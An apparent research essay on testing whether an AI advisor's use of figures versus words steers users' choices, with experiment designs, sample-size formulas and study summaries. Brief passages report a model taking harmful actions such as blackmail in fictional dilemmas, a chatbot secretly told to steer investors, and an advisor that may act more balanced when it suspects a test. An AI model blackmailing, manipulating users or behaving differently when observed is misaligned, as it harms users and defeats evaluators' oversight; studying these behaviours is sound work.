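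*Claude's new constitution* says that Anthropic generally prefers broad principles to specific rules, because a model has to handle situations nobody anticipated. It grants that rules are more predictable and easier to test, and keeps a few for especially dangerous behaviour. Under this approach, an advisor has to work out from general aims when a figure helps. Anthropic's study of personal guidance lists preserving the user's autonomy as one mark of good guidance. But an advisor could treat quoting accurate survival figures as respecting the patient's autonomy, even when the format shifts the patient's choice. A ban on manipulation could also fail to prevent this, since people usually take manipulation to mean a deliberate trick.

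An advisor probably needs both principles and rules for choosing its format. "Don't give a score unless you can name the event it predicts" is a rule specific enough to test. But how fully to describe an unmeasured factor depends too much on the user to be set by a rule. Written rules also may not cover every advisor. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it, so a company that builds a health or finance advisor should ask which rules its model follows.

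### Would the habit carry over to new fields?

A developer can't write practice questions for every decision that people bring to an advisor, so an advisor trained on treatments and job candidates also needs to choose formats well when a user asks about schools or care homes. The closest evidence on whether it would comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). That work aimed to stop Claude from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas, and did not address format.

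Training an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas similar to the test reduced harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed Claude explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which users, rather than Claude, faced a dilemma and Claude gave them thoughtful advice worked at least as well with far less text, though the conversations were quite unlike the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best.

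This suggests training the advisor on answers that explain their choice of format. In an example about treatments, the advisor could say, "I can give you a figure in months because a trial measured it. Nobody has measured how tiring the journeys are, so I'll describe one." The same reason applies to care homes, where an advisor can give figures for the fees but not for the kindness of the staff. Users would also benefit from reading the reason.

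Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents about different written rules. The same practice answers about treatments might therefore teach one model to describe whatever has no number, and another only to write more about illness. Training an advisor first on documents about a short principle on format could help even if the practice answers stayed the same.

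A format habit might not spread as well, because the best format differs between fields, while blackmail is wrong in almost any setting. An advisor that learned from the cancer case to rely on description could do harm in hiring, where consistent ratings predict performance better than overall impressions. Training on user ratings might also push the advisor back towards whatever looks confident and complete. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived later training, but the later training probably didn't reward blackmail.

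An advisor could also learn to state the reason without acting on it. Some of Pradhan and Goley's models described an interval as suspiciously narrow, then usually relied on the source anyway. A developer should therefore leave a whole field, such as finance, out of the training and check the advisor's answers there. The check should include questions best answered with a plain table of figures, such as which of two otherwise identical funds charges less. These questions would catch an advisor that has merely learned to add descriptions.

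## Testing whether an advisor's format steers users

A developer can read an advisor's answers to see whether it gave a source or described daily life, but finding out whether the format changed users' choices takes an experiment that varies the format and keeps the facts the same. Chang and colleagues ran such experiments with fixed pages, but there seems to be no published test of quantification fixation with an AI advisor.

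### The format-swap experiment

The team needs a decision in which each option is better on one factor. It then writes four answers that differ only in format. For the cancer patient's choice, they could be:

| Group | Survival on A and B | Good days on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Only survival in figures | 14 months; 11 months | "A bit over half the week"; "nearly the whole week" |
| Only good days in figures | "A little over a year"; "a little under a year" | 4 days a week; 6 days a week |
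| All figures | 14 months; 11 months | 4 days a week; 6 days a week |
| All words | "A little over a year"; "a little under a year" | "A bit over half the week"; "nearly the whole week" |

The team should pretest the phrases by asking other people what number each one stands for. If they take "a little over a year" to mean 12.5 months, the phrases make the treatments look more alike than the figures do and need revising. Chang and colleagues chose the descriptions for some of their experiments this way. The order of the treatments and the rest of the text stay the same in all four answers.

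Each participant reads one answer, assigned at random, and chooses a treatment. The steering measure is

steering = share choosing A when only survival is in figures − share choosing A when only good days are in figures

Suppose 60% choose A in the first group and 45% in the second, with 390 people in each. Steering is then 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22. The other two groups are benchmarks. If 53% choose A in both, the survival figure moved choices 7 points towards A, and the figure for good days moved them 8 points towards B. If the two benchmarks differ a lot, the phrases probably don't mean what the team intended.

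If one factor has no figure, such as the kindness of care-home staff, the team can still run half the test by keeping the description of the staff the same and giving the fees either in figures or in matching words. Repeating this with both a vague and a concrete description of the staff would show whether concrete wording reduces the figure's influence on users' choices, as comparison fluency predicts.

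### How many users the test needs

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares choosing A in two groups, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

users. The 7.85 combines the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For shares near 50%:

| True difference | Users per group | Users in all four groups |
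|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 95 | 380 |
| 10 points | 390 | 1,560 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 39,200 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of users a test needs. Comparisons with the benchmarks therefore also need large samples, because each figure on its own may account for only half the steering. If a team expects 10 points of steering in total and wants to show that the survival figure alone moved choices by 5, it needs about 1,180 users per group, even if it pools the two benchmark groups.

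A small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that the advisor doesn't steer users. With 100 users per group, the 95% interval extends about 14 points either side of the measured difference. A developer who wants to claim that steering is negligible should first decide how much is tolerable, say 5 points, and then require the whole interval to lie within that limit. Even if the true difference is zero, the test needs about 2,100 users per group for an 80% chance of meeting that requirement.

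One decision is also too few to judge an advisor that answers questions on many subjects. Each participant can make several unrelated decisions, with the format chosen at random each time, as long as nobody sees the same decision in two formats. The analysis then has to account for the fact that one person's choices tend to be similar.

### Letting users talk to the advisor

Fixed answers are a good start, but a real user can reply "How many months is that?" In a live version of the test, the advisor uses the assigned format in its first answer and then responds freely. The team should keep everyone in their original group, including those who asked for the missing figure, because people who ask probably differ from people who don't. If steering is 15 points with fixed answers and 6 in conversation, the follow-up questions reduced it.

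In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), Pilli and Nallur had 1,648 people work through classic decision problems with a chatbot. People's choices depended on how the chatbot framed the options and on which option it described as the current one. A more demanding conversation beforehand strengthened these effects in some cases, but their smaller study, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), found no clear increase. It would be sensible to run the format swap after both short and long conversations.

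Patients with a real treatment decision to make are the most informative participants, but the all-words version withholds exact survival times from them. The team should tell these patients they are in a study and show them every figure before they commit to a treatment. People who only imagine having cancer can take part in all four groups without this problem.

### What AI advice does to known biases

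*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research consultancy, describes the closest large trial. It tested 3,793 adults in the UK and US for four well-known biases. One group had no AI, a second could click to consult an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third had to consult it, and a fourth had to consult a version that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers. Within each group, half the participants saw one version of a scenario and half saw another.

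| Bias | What differed between the versions | Effect without AI | Effect when people had to consult the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | A club had already paid $300 or $30 for a room that was now the worse option | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | The taxi route that is late less often had just gone well or badly | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | People saw the number 100 or 50,000 before estimating daily US births | Median estimate moved by 24,000 | Median estimate moved by 2,000 |
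| Decoy | A magazine offered a third subscription that was plainly worse than one of the others | No increase in choices of the better one | Larger than without AI |

The first two results are encouraging because the assistant explained why the money already spent or one unlucky trip shouldn't matter. The anchoring result is less impressive than it looks, since an assistant can supply the number of births. In the decoy scenario, BIT's trials of the assistant suggest that its advice was incoherent. With two subscriptions, it could warn that the expensive one was there to distort the user's judgment, but with three, it could correctly identify the decoy and then recommend the subscription the decoy was meant to promote.

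An advisor can therefore reduce one bias and increase another, so a good result on sunk costs is weak evidence about quantification fixation. The benefits also didn't last. When participants later faced similar sunk-cost and decoy scenarios without AI, the groups did not differ significantly.

Participants dropped out at different rates. Of those who started, 94% finished in the group without AI, compared with 70% in the group that had to consult the assistant and 65% in the group that had to use the reflective version. The people who stayed may have been more patient, which could make the AI look more helpful than it was. A format-swap experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because every group uses the same advisor, but the team should still check that the groups finish at equal rates.

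*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared texts such as product reviews with models' summaries of them. The summaries changed the sentiment in 26.42% of cases, for example from neutral to negative, and gave too much weight to the beginning of the text in 10.12%. An advisor might make such changes without being asked.

The researchers then asked 70 people whether they would buy various products. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read a model's summary said yes in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original review. Both the paper and the university describe this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%.

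The gap doesn't show how much an ordinary summary sways people, because the researchers picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, which are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), only 1.4% to 2.2% of the review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one, depending on the model. A positive review more often became neutral, which would presumably reduce sales. The summaries also left things out, which gave the buyers different information, so the effect isn't steering in the strict sense.

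The earlier version also reports that making negative words less likely reduced how often one model changed the sentiment of reviews in its summaries, from 14.5% to 13.6%, but its excessive focus on the beginning rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. After a team fixes one format problem, it should repeat all its tests, because the fix may worsen another problem.

### Whether the format led to a better choice

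The steering measure doesn't show which group chose better. To find out, the team needs a task with a known answer or the users' later judgments of their choices.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a task of the first kind. Participants decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3%. From each payment of *x* units, before any growth, the investor kept

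- A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91
- B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97

Someone who paid in 50 units kept 43.7 with A and 42.7 with B. Someone who paid in 100 kept 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. The index multiplied both amounts equally, so the better fund depended only on the size of the payment, not on the market. A was better for payments up to 66 units, and B was better for larger ones.

Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. Others consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, without knowing that the researchers had told it to promote one of the funds. Of these, 87% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 34% did when the chatbot promoted the other. The model could identify the better fund, naming it in 99% of 1,000 trials when the researchers asked neutrally. Paid human advisers without professional experience swayed participants less, with 80% and 49% choosing the better fund in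 the same two conditions. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no clear difference.

Greubel and colleagues tested deliberate promotion rather than format, but a team could reuse their funds with a neutral advisor. If the advisor gives only the percentage fee as a figure, quantification fixation should push people towards B. B is the better fund for users who invest 100 units and the worse one for those who invest 50, so the team would see when the bias loses users money. The team could also test whether more people choose the better fund when the answer lists both fees in figures or when it states how much of each payment the user keeps.

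People can also prefer a source of advice without letting it change what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) reports this result for changes in donations. This seems to contradict the fund experiment, where advice changed paid choices a great deal. Perhaps people are easier to persuade about a calculation they find hard than about how generous to be.

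The cancer patient's choice has no known right answer, so the patient has to judge it. After participants choose, the team can show them both factors in every format and let them change their minds. If 12% switch in one group and 3% in another, the first group's format probably served people worse by their own standards. But many people stick with a choice just because they have made it, so this test may miss some harm.

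The team can also ask real patients months later whether they would choose the same treatment again. In BIT's taxi scenario, many people turned against the better route after one bad trip, and a patient whose treatment failed may likewise regret a sensible decision. Random assignment spreads luck roughly evenly between the groups, so the team should compare the groups' average regret instead of interpreting individual answers.

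### Testing the advisor without users

Some problems are easier to find in the advisor's answers. The team could collect 200 realistic questions and, before seeing any answers, list the factors that matter in each. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses such lists to record which points a chatbot raises. For a forecast of stock returns, for instance, the list includes the market's past growth, which favours a higher forecast, and the risk of a bubble, which favours a lower one. A team testing formats would also record whether the advisor gives each factor a figure, a range, a word or nothing.

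This would reveal habits that no single answer shows. An advisor might give figures for 90% of prices and survival times but only 20% of side effects and working hours, even where studies have measured them. The team should have two people code a sample of answers separately, and check that they agree more often than chance would produce. A common measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

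If the coders agree on 85% of factors and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.70. The donation study kept most of its criteria only if κ was at least 0.60.

Next, someone checks that every figure cites a source and appears in it. The team also asks each question 20 times, each in a new conversation. The wording will vary, but the advisor should give figures for the same factors each time, and those figures should agree. An advisor that quotes survival in months in half its answers and says "somewhat longer" in the other half will give some patients with identical cases different advice.

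Last, the team checks whether the advisor's own recommendation depends on format. It describes two options to the advisor, giving one factor in figures and the other in words, and asks which option it would recommend. It then swaps the formats and asks again. Suppose the recommendation changes in 30 of 200 decisions after the swap, but also in 8 of 200 when the team repeats the same prompt. The swap then accounts for about 22 changes, or 11% of decisions. The team should also check that these changes favour the option that is better on the factor given in figures, and repeat the test with the options in reverse order, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

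### What models would pay for comfort

An advisor's recommendations also imply how much it values each factor. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, worked out these values for hotel rooms. They gave models 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price and six other features, and asked them to choose for a user. From the choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to every feature. The implied value of a feature is

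value = weight on the feature / weight on one dollar of price

The table compares the models with guests of a Hong Kong hotel in an earlier study. Values are in Hong Kong dollars a night.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
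| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models put a lower value on the view than guests did, and a higher value on club access and refunds. Other travellers may want different things, so the guests' values aren't correct answers, but a user who lets one of these models choose would often get a club lounge instead of a harbour view.

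The prompt described the club at greater length than the other features, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues removed those details, Llama's value for club access fell from 1,874 to 864. This is the closest evidence that presentation affects a model's own choice. The researchers attribute the fall to the length of the description, but shortening it also removed information. A club with free breakfast is worth more than one that may offer nothing, so some of the fall is reasonable.

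Adding a sentence about the user to the prompt had much larger effects. When the prompt said that an employer was paying and wanted the user to be comfortable, Gemini's implied value for club access rose from 849 to about 92,600. The formula divides by the weight on price, so this increase mostly means that price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always picked the cheaper room.

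Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models from 2024 how much money would justify an inconvenience to the user. Gemini 2.0 Flash required €0.20 to accept a 60-minute wait, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet required €11.09. The amounts for a 5-kilometre walk ranged from €1.64 to €22.25. Llama accepted an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance for about €1 and GPT-4o for about €149, while Mixtral refused every amount offered. Some models also turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, apparently because the offer seemed suspicious.

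These prices also depended on wording. When the user asked in the first person, GPT-4o's price for the wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while DeepSeek's rose from €1.82 to €4.41. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but the method is still useful. A team could describe the wait once as "60 minutes" and once as "about as long as a television drama". The difference between the two prices would measure the format's effect on the advisor in euros.

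### Simulated users

Recruiting 1,560 people for every decision is slow, so a team may want to simulate users with language models. In Pilli and Nallur's smaller study of this approach, 1,100 people talked with a chatbot and then made a choice, such as between a teaching job at a prestigious college and one with a better chance of a permanent contract. Some read that they already worked at one of the colleges. The researchers then gave language models each person's conversation, age, sex and other details, and asked the models to answer as that person would.

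GPT-4.1 predicted individual choices with a precision of 68.5% at best. Replacing the person's replies with random text hardly reduced the precision, so the model was mostly predicting what people in general would do. Such predictions might be good enough for a format-swap test, which compares groups.

The group results are more worrying. For the teaching jobs, Pilli and Nallur report an effect of 0.46 among people and 2.78 among simulated people, on a scale that goes up to about 3.14. An effect of 2.78 requires one of the two shares being compared to be at least 97% and the other at most 3%. Among real people, 70% of those who already worked at the prestigious college chose it, compared with 53% of those who worked at the other one.

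The study's human figures are also doubtful as measures of bias. They match the difference between how often people stayed with one option and how often they stayed with the other. A more natural measure is how much more often people choose an option when it is the current one. By that measure, the counts in the paper give 17 points for the teaching jobs, 37 for a budget decision and 52 for an investment, where Pilli and Nallur report no effect. So it is unclear how well the models reproduced the bias, but the simulated users were much too unanimous by either measure.

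In a format-swap test, users who nearly all choose alike will produce steering close to zero or close to 100 points. Pilli and Nallur also found that telling GPT-4.1 to be prone to biases made it exaggerate them, and that GPT-5 matched people less well than GPT-4.1 did. Newer models therefore won't necessarily match people better, but Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that more advanced or larger models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences. Both findings could be right, because answering such a question directly is a different task from imitating a particular person.

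For now, simulated users are best for finding confusing phrases and choosing which versions to test on people. Before relying on them further, a team should check whether they reproduce its existing results from real users. Those results should be unpublished, because a model's training data may include the results of famous experiments. Pilli and Nallur raise this possibility for their own scenarios, which come from well-known studies.

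The advisor might also recognise that it is being tested, because two options that are each better on exactly one factor look like an experiment. It could then write a more balanced answer than usual. Test questions should therefore resemble real ones, with typing errors, irrelevant details and sometimes a third option. The team can then compare the test answers with those the advisor gives in ordinary use, if users have agreed to this. If the advisor describes daily life in 80% of test answers about treatments but only 40% of ordinary ones, the test results don't apply to the advice that patients get.
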